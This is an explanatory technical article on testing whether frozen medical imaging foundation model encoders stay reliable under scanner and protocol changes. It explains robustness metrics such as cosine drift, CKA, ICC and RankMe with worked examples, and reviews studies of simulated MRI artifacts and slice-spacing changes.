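# Testing whether medical imaging foundation models stay reliable when scanners and protocols change

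## Acquisition shift and frozen medical image encoders

A medical imaging foundation model is a neural network that developers pretrain on a large, varied collection of scans or tissue slides and then reuse for many tasks. Its main part, the encoder, turns an image into an embedding, a vector of typically several hundred to a few thousand numbers that other programs use in place of the image. The embedding should describe the patient, but it also depends on how the hospital made the image, including the scanner, its settings, the stain and the reconstruction software. Acquisition shift is a change in those conditions while the biology stays the same. Researchers test encoders for robustness to this shift because a tool that works on one scanner's images may fail on another's, and the cause may be the embedding rather than the tool.

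### Pretraining without labels

Medical images are plentiful, but few have expert labels. The review *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) attributes the shortage to cost, privacy rules and the need for specialists. Developers therefore rely on self-supervised learning, in which the model trains on tasks whose answers come from the images themselves. Three kinds of task are common.

Contrastive learning makes two altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours, and trains the encoder to give both copies similar embeddings. It also trains the encoder to give different images dissimilar embeddings, so that it doesn't map every image to the same vector.

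Self-distillation trains a student network to match a teacher network's output on the same image. The student also receives smaller crops of the image. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's, so the method needs no labels or contrasting images.

Masked reconstruction hides patches of an image and trains an encoder and a decoder together to fill them in. Developers then keep the encoder for other uses.

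These encoders are trained on large image collections. In *VoxForge*, Anirudh and Thiagarajan (2026) trained an encoder by self-distillation on 235,000 MRI and CT volumes and compared it with nnFoundation, which was trained by masked reconstruction on 2.1 million volumes. In pathology, Li, Amidi and colleagues (2026) trained their model, *HERO*, on 500 million small image tiles from about 575,000 slides.

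None of the three tasks specifies which image features come from the patient and which from the machine. In contrastive learning and self-distillation, the alterations made to the images partly determine which features the encoder learns to ignore. Anirudh and Thiagarajan randomly remapped MRI intensities, and Li and colleagues varied stain colours, to make the embedding depend less on these properties. The embedding can still encode scanner traits that the alterations don't change. Masked reconstruction may even favour such traits, since noise texture and contrast help to predict missing pixels.

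### Frozen embeddings and linear probes

*Beyond the Encoder* (2026) describes two ways developers use an encoder after pretraining. They either fine-tune it, which changes its weights for one task, or keep it "frozen", which means leaving the weights unchanged and using the embeddings as they are. With a frozen encoder, only the small model on top of it, often called a head, needs training.

The simplest head is a linear probe. It computes a score *w·z + b*, a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding *z* plus a constant, and predicts disease when the score exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts only *w* and *b*. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced such probes as a way to examine what the layers of a network contain, and they are now a standard test of pretraining. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*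 (2020), Chen, Kornblith and colleagues reported that a linear classifier on their contrastive embeddings correctly classified 76.5% of images in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. That accuracy matched that of a standard network trained with labels from the start.

A probe can only use the information in the encoder's embedding. If two patients have the same embedding, no choice of *w* can separate them. A new scanner that shifts the embedding along *w* also changes the score.

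### What counts as acquisition shift

Most later work follows the definition of acquisition shift in *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019). The paper distinguishes the patient's true anatomy *Z*, which nobody observes directly, from the image *X* and the label *Y*. Acquisition shift is a change in *P(X|Z)*, meaning that the same anatomy now yields a different image.

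The same brain looks different in an MRI scan at 3 tesla, a field strength common in research, than on a 1.5 tesla clinical machine. In *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability*, Avci, Borges and colleagues (2026) point out that echo time, repetition time, vendor and reconstruction settings also alter its appearance. In CT, a protocol with slices 5 mm apart shows an organ in a fifth as many slices as one with 1 mm spacing. The chest radiographs in the PadChest collection come from two machines, and a clinic that replaced one with the other would change its images even if its patient population stayed the same. In pathology, acquisition shift can occur when a laboratory scans the same glass slide on a second device or stains the tissue with another protocol.

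Several other things can change between two sets of images. Castro and colleagues sort them as follows.

| Shift | What changes | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | *P(X\|Z)*, how anatomy becomes an image | scanner, resolution, contrast, protocol |
| Population | *P(Z)*, the anatomy of the people imaged | age, sex, habits, genetics |
| Prevalence | *P(Y)*, how common the disease is | ratio of cases to controls |
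| Annotation | *P(Y\|X)*, the label an image receives | grading policy, experience of the annotator |
| Manifestation | *P(Z\|Y)*, how the disease appears in the body | different forms of the same disease |

Terminology varies between papers. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) groups acquisition and population changes together as "covariate shift". *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses "conditional shift" for any change in *P(X|Y)*, whether it comes from the scanner or from the tumours. These categories suit someone who has only images and labels, but they are too broad for testing an encoder, because an embedding should change with the tumour but not with the scanner.

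Hospital data rarely separate changes in acquisition cleanly from changes in the patients. In an example from Castro and colleagues, a team develops a brain tumour model on 3 tesla research scans of mostly older patients, then deploys it on 1.5 tesla scanners in ordinary clinics. Image quality changes, but so do the patients' ages, and with them brain size and the mix of tumour types. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) describes the same problem in real datasets. CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, two widely used sets of chest X-rays, differ in both equipment and population. Two dermatology datasets, one from the United States and one from Australia and New Zealand, also differ in disease prevalence and season. Selection adds further differences, since a dataset with biopsy results contains only the skin lesions that a doctor already found suspicious.

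Roschewitz and colleagues note that a new scanner can alter a model's outputs in much the same way as a rise in disease prevalence would. Recalibrating the outputs often corrects for a change in prevalence, but it may make the predicted probabilities much worse when the scanner has changed instead.

It also permits shortcut learning, in which a predictor relies on a feature that accompanies the label in the training data but does not indicate disease. Suppose one hospital supplies most of the tumour slides and another most of the healthy ones. A probe can then score well by recognising the first hospital's stain. Testing on slides from the same two hospitals will not reveal the problem, because the stain still predicts the label. Accuracy falls only when that correlation changes, for example when the first hospital begins to send healthy tissue.

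### Three properties that share the name "robustness"

Authors who call an encoder robust to acquisition shift may mean any of three things: that a patient's embedding stays the same when the scanner or protocol changes, that patients with similar embeddings under one protocol also have similar embeddings under the other, or that a predictor trained under one setting still works under another.

In *REFORM-3D*, Assefa, Naseer and colleagues (2026) measured cosine drift, centered kernel alignment (CKA) and semantic transfer on the same images. They resampled each scan to wider slice spacings, up to 5 mm for CT and 6 mm for MRI, so the anatomy stayed the same. Cosine drift measures how much the direction of a scan's embedding changes, with 0 meaning no change. CKA measures how well the relations among scans are preserved, with 1 as the best value. Semantic transfer is the balanced accuracy of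 a probe trained at one spacing and applied unchanged at another, where guessing gives 50%. The results below come from four combinations of encoder and dataset.

| Encoder and dataset | Cosine drift | CKA | Semantic transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMind, heart CT (ImageCAS) | 0.002 | 0.53 | 50% |
| Med3DINO-ISO, heart CT (ImageCAS) | 0.22 | 0.93 | 53% |
| MiM, MRI (TotalSegmentator-MR) | 0.0001 | 0.999 | 56% |
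| Med3DINO-SA, abdominal CT (AbdomenAtlas) | 0.18 | 0.85 | 81% |

OpenMind's embeddings hardly moved, but the relations among patients were largely lost. This is probably because the encoder, pretrained mainly on brain MRI, gives all heart CTs nearly the same vector, so even a tiny movement can change their relative positions. Med3DINO-ISO's embeddings moved a lot, but the relations among patients stayed mostly intact. MiM scored almost perfectly on drift and CKA, but its probe did little better than guessing. Med3DINO-SA drifted far more than most of the encoders tested and had the best transfer on its dataset.

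The MiM result is ambiguous because a low transfer score can mean either that the change of spacing made the probe fail or that the embedding never encoded which organs are present in the scan. Low drift doesn't show that an embedding is useful, since an encoder that returned the same vector for every image would have zero drift. Measuring accuracy at an unchanged spacing helps distinguish the two explanations for a low transfer score.

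The shift alone can also make a probe fail. Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers, (100, 1) for diseased patients and (100, −1) for healthy ones, and a probe predicts disease when the second number is above zero. A new scanner adds 3 to the second number, giving (100, 4) and (100, 2). The cosine drift is below 0.0005 and the two groups are exactly as far apart as before, but the probe now predicts disease for every patient.

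A scanner can also change embeddings greatly without changing any prediction. When it shifts an embedding by a vector *δ*, the probe's score changes by *w·δ*. If *δ* lies in directions to which the probe gives no weight, predictions stay the same even if the embedding moves far and the relations among patients change. Large drift therefore does not by itself show that an encoder is unreliable, but a probe with a different *w* might still be affected.

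Drift also depends on which vector one takes from the network as the embedding. The figures for Med3DINO-SA come from its class token, a vector that summarizes the whole scan. When Assefa and colleagues averaged the image patch vectors instead, drift fell from 0.18 to 0.05 while transfer stayed near 80%. A robustness figure therefore applies to a particular combination of encoder, embedding and dataset.

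### One encoder, many tools

The distinction matters in practice because a single frozen encoder can support many tools. Anirudh and Thiagarajan used one set of weights to outline organs and lesions, classify COVID-19 on chest CT, detect abdominal injuries and align scans with one another, training only the heads. In *DINOv3*, which presents a family of encoders pretrained mostly on natural images, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) note that one pass through a frozen network can serve several tasks, which saves a good deal of computation.

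Tools built on the same frozen encoder share its weaknesses. Li and colleagues write that whatever acquisition signal the encoder carries, "the downstream model inherits". When a hospital with separately trained networks buys a new scanner, some networks may fail and others may not, and their developers can retrain them one by one. With a shared frozen encoder, the input to every tool changes at once. Each tool has its own weights *w*, so one may keep working while another fails, and a good test result for one is weak evidence that another works. Developers can retrain each tool's head on images from the new scanner, but they cannot restore information that the encoder has lost.

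Researchers investigate the problem with five kinds of study.

- **Simulated changes.** Researchers alter an existing image, as Assefa and colleagues did with slice spacing, and ask whether that one alteration affects the embedding. The anatomy is identical by construction, though the alteration may not resemble what a real scanner does.
- **The same subject on several devices.** Repeated scans of a patient, a tissue section or a test object show whether a real change of equipment moves the embedding. Such data are scarce.
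- **Pooled hospital data.** With images from many sites, one can ask whether an image's nearest neighbours share its disease or its hospital. The answer reflects every difference between the sites, including their patients.
- **Accuracy on new datasets.** Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, trained probes on blood-cell images from one source and applied them unchanged to three others. This design tests whether a tool still works elsewhere, but it cannot by itself identify the cause of a failure.
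- **Removal of the acquisition signal.** Avci and colleagues converted brain scans to a common appearance and then checked whether a classifier could still recognise the site and whether another model could still estimate the patient's age. Studies of this kind ask whether the scanner's traces can go while the biology stays.

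## Measuring how an embedding changes when only the acquisition changes

A matched pair is two images of the same subject that differ only in acquisition. Suppose a hospital images *n* patients on its old scanner and again on a new one, and a frozen encoder turns patient *i*'s two images into the embeddings *xᵢ* (old) and *yᵢ* (new). Stacking the embeddings as rows gives two matrices, *X* and *Y*. Researchers compare *X* and *Y* in several ways, each of which misses some failures that another detects.

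### Cosine drift

Cosine drift compares a patient's two embeddings directly:

drift(*i*) = 1 − (*xᵢ* · *yᵢ*) / (‖*xᵢ*‖ ‖*yᵢ*‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings. Drift is 0 when they point in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. Drift does not change when an embedding becomes longer or shorter, although a linear probe's score does. Papers usually report the average drift over patients, which can hide large drift in a few of them.

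A very small drift can still mix patients up. Suppose patient A has the embedding (10, 10.1) and patient B has (10.1, 10), and the two embeddings swap on the new scanner. The cosine between the vectors is 202/202.01, so each patient's drift, measured as one minus the cosine, is about 0.00005. If A has the disease and B does not, a probe that separated them on the old scanner now gets both wrong.

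The drift is so small because both patients' embeddings share a large component, roughly (10, 10). Subtracting the old scanner's mean embedding, (10.05, 10.05), leaves (−0.05, 0.05) for patient A before the change and (0.05, −0.05) after it. These vectors point in opposite directions, so the drift is now 2, the maximum. Repeating the calculation with the old mean subtracted from both sets of embeddings is therefore a quick way to check whether a shared component is hiding drift.

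### Why drift needs a yardstick

A drift of 0.01 may be negligible for one encoder and disastrous for another. It depends on how far apart the encoder places different patients. Dividing by that distance gives a more useful figure:

relative drift = average drift between scanners / average cosine distance between different patients on one scanner

In the example of the swapped patients, changing the scanner moves an embedding as far as changing the patient does. Both distances are 0.00005, so their ratio is 1.

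An embedding drifts slightly even between repeat scans of one patient on one device, because of noise, positioning and breathing. This drift is a lower limit for the drift to expect between devices. If repeat scans drift by 0.010 and scans from two devices by 0.012, the change of device explains little of the drift. In *Impact of CT dose on AI performance*, Martín Asiain, Amirian and colleagues (2026) collected data that allow this comparison. They scanned a liver phantom, an object that imitates human tissue, on 13 CT scanners at five radiation doses, with ten repeats at almost every combination.

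Relative drift also identifies an encoder that returns the same vector for every image, because its drift and the distance between patients are both zero, which leaves the ratio undefined. Some real encoders have a milder form of this problem. Assefa and colleagues compared organ embeddings before and after a change in slice spacing. With VoCo, an encoder pretrained on CT, the same organ had a cosine similarity of 0.99 across spacings, but different organs still averaged 0.86. With Med3DINO-SA, the figures were 0.96 and 0.37, so its embeddings moved more when the spacing changed but kept the organs much further apart.

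### Centered kernel alignment

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare neural networks. CKA measures whether patients who are similar in *X* are also similar in *Y*. The calculation has three steps.

1. Subtract the mean of each column from *X* and from *Y*.
2. Within each set, take the inner product of every pair of patients. This gives two *n* × *n* matrices, *K* = *XXᵀ* and *L* = *YYᵀ*.
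3. Compare the two matrices entry by entry:

CKA = Σ *KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ* / √(Σ *Kᵢⱼ*² × Σ *Lᵢⱼ*²)

This is linear CKA, the usual version. A score of 1 means the two patterns of inner products are the same apart from scale.

CKA does not change when one set of embeddings is rotated, mirrored or scaled by a common factor. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this property because two networks trained from different random starting points may hold similar information in different coordinates. But a test of acquisition shift uses one encoder, and a probe depends on that encoder's coordinates. If a new scanner reversed the sign of every centered embedding, CKA would stay at 1 while a probe with its threshold at the mean would reverse all its decisions. The swapped patients are an example of this problem. CKA is always 1 with only two patients, but it would also be 1 with a hundred if the new scanner mirrored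 the whole set.

CKA is also unaffected by a shift that all images share, such as the added 3 that made a probe classify every patient as diseased in the earlier example. This is because CKA subtracts each scanner's mean before comparing the embeddings. Suppose the embedding is a single number, with healthy patients at 0, diseased patients at 2, and the probe's threshold at 1. Adding 3 moves the classes to 3 and 5, so the probe classifies every patient as diseased. If the classes are the same size, subtracting the mean puts them at −1 and 1 on both scanners, so the centered data are identical and CKA is exactly 1.

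Reporting the distance between the two scanners' mean embeddings alongside CKA would reveal such a shift. This kind of shift is also the easiest to correct, since one can subtract the same vector from every new image's embedding.

### Errors in CKA and how to correct them

The standard formula gives high scores to unrelated data when embeddings contain more numbers than there are images. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, cite an approximation for random data. When both sets have *d* numbers per image, it reduces to

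CKA for unrelated data ≈ *d* / (*d* + *n* + 1)

Two unrelated sets of embeddings would score about 0.89 with 95 patients and 768 numbers per embedding. Murphy and colleagues compared a random matrix of 1,024 rows with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. The standard score rose as they added columns, even though the matrices were unrelated. When they compared image networks with magnetic recordings of people's brain activity, the score was the same whether they paired each recording with the right picture or a random one.

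The bias comes from the diagonals of *K* and *L*, which hold each image's inner product with itself. Those entries are never negative, so they raise the score even when the sets are unrelated. Debiased CKA sets the diagonals to zero and corrects for the centering. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, give the estimator. If *K̃* and *L̃* are the uncentered inner-product matrices with zero diagonals, and *rᵢ* and *sᵢ* are their row sums, it can be written as

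*H*(*K*, *L*) = [Σ *K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ* − 2 Σ *rᵢsᵢ* / (*n* − 2) + (Σ *rᵢ*)(Σ *sᵢ*) / ((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2))] / (*n*(*n* − 3))

Debiased CKA is then *H*(*K*, *L*) / √(*H*(*K*, *K*) × *H*(*L*, *L*)). It needs at least four images, averages about zero for unrelated data and can be slightly negative.

The correction matters in medical imaging because matched sets are often small. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (Mielcarz, Klaaby and Ghazi, 2026) applied the standard formula to 95 patients per type of MRI scan, with embeddings of 512 to 2,048 numbers. Real embeddings usually vary mostly along a few directions, which lowers the chance score, and one of the paper's encoders did score close to zero on some artifacts. But the chance score may differ between encoders, which makes their CKA values hard to compare directly.

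Random noise can also raise standard CKA, as *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found in a study of text representations. Debiased CKA stayed near its original level when noise was added. A scanner that made embeddings noisier might therefore appear to preserve the relations among patients better than it does.

Chun and colleagues warn that debiased CKA can still be too low when researchers observe only a sample of the features. Under their formula, two perfectly aligned populations of neurons that vary along 300 dimensions would score about 0.40 if an experiment recorded 200 neurons from each. This is mainly a problem for brain recordings, since an encoder's whole embedding is available. It could affect encoder comparisons if a researcher kept only a random part of each embedding to save computation.

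A more general correction is to measure the chance score directly. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) does this by shuffling the rows of *Y* many times, so that patients no longer match, and recomputing the score each time. Results below a high percentile of the shuffled scores are set to zero, and the rest are rescaled so that the maximum remains 1. A researcher who reports the best of several layers must also pick the best layer in each shuffled run, because the highest of many chance scores will be higher than a typical one. This procedure works for any similarity measure, but it only establishes that a relation is stronger than chance, and two images of the same patient should pass that test easily.

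Gröger and colleagues also examine the fraction of an image's *k* nearest neighbours that are the same in both sets. The fraction expected by chance is *k*/(*n* − 1), whatever the length of the embedding. With 95 patients and ten neighbours, that is about 11%.

Even with these corrections, a few directions can dominate the score. Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA weights each direction by the variance it explains. Suppose the variance among patients is 100 along a direction that reflects body size and 1 along a direction that reflects disease. If the new scanner erases the disease direction and leaves the other intact, CKA is still 0.99995, but a probe for the disease would do no better than chance. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier experiments in which removing low-variance directions clearly reduced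 probe accuracy but hardly affected CKA.

Giving every direction equal weight can make a score uninformative when there are too few images. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a score unaffected by invertible linear changes, including changes to the scale of each direction, gives the same result for all embeddings that have at least as many independent directions as there are images.

CKA can also be far too low. Davari and colleagues prove that moving a single point far enough can make the score collapse. If one of 100 scans becomes an outlier and the other 99 embeddings are unchanged, their formula gives a limit of about 0.05, assuming that the outlier's original embedding had average length and that variation is spread over about 25 effective dimensions. One scan with a severe metal artifact might have a similar effect. They also show that CKA can fall while every prediction stays correct,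 because a whole class can move without crossing the classifier's boundary. It is worth recomputing CKA without the most extreme scans before concluding that an encoder has failed.

### Same-subject retrieval

Retrieval tests whether a patient's new image is closer to that patient's old image than to anyone else's. For each new embedding, one ranks all the old embeddings by cosine similarity and checks which comes first:

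top-1 retrieval = share of patients *i* for whom cos(*yᵢ*, *xⱼ*) is largest at *j* = *i*

Guessing gives 1/*n*. The other patients act as a yardstick, so an encoder cannot do well by giving all images nearly the same vector.

The score depends heavily on who those other patients are. Finding one person among 20 is easier than among 2,000, and people of varied ages and body sizes are easier to tell apart than similar people. Results for two encoders are comparable only if both use the same list of patients. A harder version of the test adds other patients' images from the new scanner to the candidates. An encoder then fails whenever a shared scanner makes scans of two people look more alike than two scans of one person. The robustness index applies a related idea to pooled hospital data.

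A high retrieval score does not show that the embedding preserves signs of disease, because the encoder might recognise a patient by an implant or a tissue section by its outline. Assefa and colleagues instead use retrieval to test whether an organ in a CT scan matches the same organ in MRI scans, usually from other people.

### Intraclass correlation coefficient

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) treats each number in the embedding as a measurement and each acquisition setting as a rater. It asks how much of the variation in that number comes from the objects scanned. Martín Asiain and colleagues used the five radiation doses as raters. Their targets were 1,608 combinations of scanner, tissue region, reconstruction method and repetition. For each feature they calculated

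ICC(3,*k*) = (MSB − MSE) / MSB

Here MSB is the mean square between targets, and MSE is the variation that remains after removing each target's average and each dose's average. The paper describes MSB as variation between dose levels, but that cannot be right for this design, because a perfectly stable feature would then have no variation in the numerator or denominator.

This ICC removes each dose's average, so an offset shared by all patients does not lower the score. In the example where the scanner adds 3 to everything, it is 1, while an ICC that requires absolute agreement would be about 0.37 for two healthy and two diseased patients. Removing shared offsets may help explain why CT-FM, a CT foundation model in the study, had a high ICC even though a classifier could partly recover the dose from its embeddings.

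The *k* in the name means that the score is the reliability of the average over all *k* settings. If a single scan has a reliability of 0.5, the average over five doses has a reliability of 0.83. A patient normally has one scan at one dose, so the single-scan figure is closer to clinical use.

ICC also depends on how much the targets differ. Mixing cysts with normal tissue increases MSB, which raises ICC even if the effect of dose is unchanged. The targets in this study also included different scanners, so a feature that strongly reflected the scanner could appear more stable across doses. Averaging ICC over an embedding weights every feature equally. Martín Asiain and colleagues note that a trained classifier would give noisy features less weight.

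### RankMe

RankMe estimates how many directions an embedding set effectively uses. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, developed it to judge self-supervised encoders without labels. One computes the singular values *σ₁*, *σ₂*, ... of the embedding matrix, which measure its spread along successive directions, and divides each by their sum to get the shares *pₖ*. Then

RankMe = exp(−Σ *pₖ* log *pₖ*)

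In practice, adding a tiny constant to each share avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Four equal singular values give a score of 4. If one singular value makes up 97% of the total and the other three make up 1% each, the score is about 1.2.

To test acquisition shift with RankMe, one calculates it separately for the old and new images. A sharp fall suggests that the new embeddings have collapsed onto fewer directions. But the calculation doesn't use which old and new images come from the same patient, so shuffling the patients on the new scanner would leave the score unchanged. Random noise can also raise RankMe by spreading the embeddings over more directions, so an increase does not mean that the encoder has captured more anatomy. Mielcarz and colleagues found many artifacts that lowered CKA while RankMe hardly changed.

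Comparing RankMe scores across architectures is misleading. The score cannot exceed the number of images or the length of the embedding, whichever is smaller. With 95 patients, an encoder that produces 2,048 numbers can score at most 95, and centering lowers the limit to 94. Encoders also have different distributions of singular values, even on clean images. Garrido and colleagues, who used 25,600 images per estimate, advise comparing only different runs of one training method. In their experiments, a high rank was necessary for good accuracy but did not guarantee it.

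*Mind the Gap* (2026) uses RankMe to examine how pathology encoders respond to changes in magnification, partly because it tracked accuracy on downstream tasks in earlier benchmarks. Comparing one encoder's RankMe scores across magnifications is reasonable, but ranking different encoders by those scores is harder to justify.

### Semantic transfer

For a classifier trained at setting *a* and applied unchanged to other patients' embeddings from setting *b*, semantic transfer is the balanced accuracy:

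SemTrans(*a* → *b*) = average, over the classes, of the share of *b* images in that class that the classifier labels correctly

Assefa and colleagues trained logistic regression classifiers in five folds, with no patient in both the training and test sets. They calculated the mean and spread of each feature from the training images only and applied the same values to images at the new spacing. A classifier is unchanged only if any rescaling of its features is also unchanged. Recalculating the mean on the new images would have removed any shift they had in common. In the example where the scanner adds 3, this would restore perfect accuracy and hide the failure.

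It also helps to report a measure that does not depend on the threshold, such as the area under the ROC curve, which measures ranking. When the scanner adds 3, semantic transfer falls to 50%, but the area under the curve stays at 1 because every diseased patient still scores higher than every healthy one. This suggests that a new threshold would fix the classifier. If both measures fall, the new scanner has probably disturbed the information the classifier uses.

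A transfer result applies only to the label being predicted. Assefa and colleagues trained classifiers on heart CT scans to predict whether the volume of the marked coronary arteries fell in the lowest, middle or highest third. Poor transfer on that task is little evidence about transfer when predicting heart disease. They also averaged results over all six pairings of a training spacing with a different test spacing, which can hide a failure in one of them. Martín Asiain and colleagues instead reported results for every pair of training and test doses, and some methods did much worse when trained at the highest dose and tested at the lowest.

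The table gives the results for the two worked examples and for an encoder that returns a constant vector. RankMe uses centered embeddings.

| Measure | Two patients swap | Scanner adds 3 to every score | Same vector for every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine drift | 0.00005 | not meaningful for a single number | 0 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 | undefined |
| Top-1 retrieval | 0% | healthy patients match diseased ones, if ranked by distance | chance |
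| ICC(3,*k*) | undefined, as the patients' averages are equal | 1 | undefined |
| RankMe | unchanged | unchanged | undefined |
| Semantic transfer | 0% | 50% | 50% |

### UMAP plots

Many papers also show embeddings as two-dimensional maps made with UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection). The method builds a network of nearest neighbours in the original space, then searches for a two-dimensional layout that keeps neighbours together. It cannot preserve all the original distances, so the gaps between clusters and the sizes of clusters are not reliable measurements. The layout also depends on the number of neighbours, the minimum spacing between points and the random seed.

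UMAP and CKA can give conflicting results even when both are calculated correctly. If a new scanner shifts every patient's embedding by the same amount, the UMAP map may show one cluster per scanner while CKA remains at 1. Mielcarz and colleagues therefore treat their maps as exploratory. They placed clean and corrupted scans on the same map, which is necessary because positions on separately fitted maps can't be compared. Such a map can suggest that an encoder separates scanners, but testing this requires a measurement in the original embedding space.

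## Tests with simulated acquisition changes

Altering a stored scan in software leaves the anatomy unchanged and lets a researcher control exactly how strong the alteration is. Two studies from 2026 tested frozen 3D encoders this way. Mielcarz and colleagues added artifacts, such as noise and stripes, to brain MRI scans. Assefa and colleagues changed the distance between slices in CT and MRI scans.

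### How to simulate an MRI artifact

An MRI scanner records k-space, a grid of numbers that an inverse Fourier transform turns into an image. Each point in k-space describes one wave of light and dark stripes, and the transform adds these waves together. Points near the centre describe broad differences in brightness, and points near the edge describe fine detail. Every wave crosses the whole image, so a fault at one point in k-space affects all of it.

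Mielcarz and colleagues first rescaled the brightness of each scan to between 0 and 1. For spikes, ghosting and Gibbs ringing, they computed each scan's k-space, altered it and transformed the result back into an image. They applied noise, blur, bias fields and contrast changes directly to the voxels, which are the 3D equivalent of pixels.

Simulated spikes imitate electrical interference, which can add a false value to k-space and so cause stripes across the image. *k-Space tutorial* explains that the spike's position determines the angle and spacing of the stripes. Mielcarz and colleagues added two spikes at random positions, each *α* times as large as the largest value in k-space. That largest value is the sum of all the voxels, so each spike becomes a wave whose height is *α* times the scan's average brightness. They tested five values of *α*, from 0.45 to 1.05.

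In ghosting, faint copies of the body appear beside the real one. It occurs when rhythmic motion during the scan, such as breathing, makes k-space lines recorded at different moments inconsistent with each other. The simulation multiplies every third line along one axis by a factor *α* below 1. This dims the brain slightly and adds two copies of it, each shifted by a third of the image width. Each copy has (1 − *α*)/3 of the original brightness, which is 10% at the mildest setting (*α* = 0.7) and 18% at the strongest (*α* = 0.45).

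Gibbs ringing is a set of ripples beside sharp edges. It arises because a scanner has time to record only part of k-space, which leaves out the highest spatial frequencies. *Cardiovascular magnetic resonance artefacts* puts the largest ripple at about 9% of the brightness difference across the edge, whatever the resolution. The simulation keeps only the central k-space lines along one axis, from 169 at the mildest setting to 107 at the strongest, which also blurs the image. BraTS scans, the kind used here, normally have 240 voxels along that axis, so the simulation keeps 70% to 45% of the lines.

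Rician noise comes from the way a scanner combines two noisy parts of its signal into one brightness. For a voxel of brightness *I*, the simulated value is

√((*I* + *σε₁*)² + (*σε₂*)²)

where *ε₁* and *ε₂* are random draws from a standard normal distribution and *σ* sets the strength. The result cannot be negative, so noise makes dark areas brighter. A black background rises to about 1.25*σ* on average, which is 0.09 at the mildest setting (*σ* = 0.07) and 0.19 at the strongest (*σ* = 0.15).

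A bias field is a gradual change in brightness across the scan. The simulation leaves the centre unchanged and darkens each voxel by an amount that grows with the square of its distance from the centre. At the middle of each face of the volume, brightness falls to 85% at the mildest setting and 65% at the strongest.

The two remaining artifacts are Gaussian blur, which averages each voxel with its neighbours, and gamma correction, which raises each brightness to a power *γ*. A mid-grey of 0.5 becomes 0.76 at *γ* = 0.4 and 0.25 at *γ* = 2. The five gamma settings run from brightening to darkening, with the weakest change in the middle, so a higher setting doesn't mean a stronger artifact.

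### Five encoders under seven artifacts

Mielcarz and colleagues used brain tumour MRI from 95 patients in BraTS-Africa, a collection from six centres in Nigeria. Each patient had four sequences, which are types of MRI scan that show tissues with different contrast. The researchers applied seven artifacts, each at five settings, to the 380 original volumes, producing 13,300 corrupted volumes to compare with the originals.

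They passed every volume through five frozen encoders. For each artifact, setting and sequence, they calculated CKA, which measures how well the relations among patients are preserved. The table summarises the results for T1 scans. The other three sequences gave broadly similar results.

| Encoder | Pretraining | CKA stayed high under | CKA fell under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3DINO | self-distillation on 100,000 volumes of many organs | noise, blur, gamma, ghosting, Gibbs ringing | spikes and strong bias fields, gradually |
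| NeuroVFM | predicting the embeddings of hidden regions in 5.24 million brain MRI and CT volumes | blur, gamma, ghosting, Gibbs ringing | spikes |
| Neuro-SimCLR | contrastive learning on 44,958 brain MRI scans | ghosting, Gibbs ringing | noise, bias fields, spikes |
| BrainFM | several tasks at once, on about 7,800 real images plus synthetic ones | most artifacts at mild settings | noise, blur, bias fields, spikes, ghosting, Gibbs ringing |
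| BrainIAC | contrastive learning on 32,015 brain MRI scans | few artifacts | most artifacts, to nearly zero under spikes, ghosting and Gibbs ringing |

3DINO was the most stable encoder and BrainIAC the most sensitive. NeuroVFM had about 50 times as many training volumes as 3DINO but was much more sensitive to spikes. BrainIAC was trained only on brain MRI, yet it still did worst on brain MRI. These two cases show that neither more training data nor specialised training guarantees robustness.

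The tests do not show why 3DINO did best, because the five encoders differ in architecture, training task, data and preprocessing all at once, as Mielcarz and colleagues acknowledge. One likely reason is that its training already included versions of three of the seven test artifacts. *A generalizable 3D framework and model for self-supervised learning in medical imaging* (2025), which introduced 3DINO, lists contrast changes, added noise and Gibbs ringing among the alterations made to the training images. The list omits spikes and bias fields, which lowered 3DINO's CKA most, but it also omits ghosting, under which 3DINO stayed stable.

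BrainFM's training may have made it more sensitive to bias fields. One of the encoder's training tasks was to estimate the bias field (*A Modality-agnostic Multi-task Foundation Model for Human Brain Imaging*, 2025), which requires the encoder to keep information about the field.

Preprocessing also affects what these tests measure. 3DINO's software shrinks each scan to 112 voxels per side. If the original has 240, the smaller grid cannot represent the detail that the four mildest Gibbs settings remove, so those settings barely test the encoder. BrainIAC's software shrinks scans further, to 96 voxels per side, yet its CKA fell almost to zero under Gibbs ringing, so lost detail is very unlikely to be the cause.

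A more likely cause is that BrainIAC's software rescales brightness using the mean and spread of the non-zero voxels. BraTS scans normally come with the skull removed and the background set to exactly zero, so in an original scan the non-zero voxels are the brain. Spikes, ghosting, ringing and noise leave small positive values in the background. The calculation then includes the background, which changes the brightness of the brain in the image the encoder receives. Repeating the test with a fixed outline of the brain would show how much of the fall in CKA comes from the encoder.

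In many of the tests, CKA fell while RankMe, which estimates how many directions the embeddings use, barely changed. Mielcarz and colleagues saw this most clearly for blur, bias fields, spikes and ghosting. A researcher who checked only for collapsed embeddings would have missed the problem.

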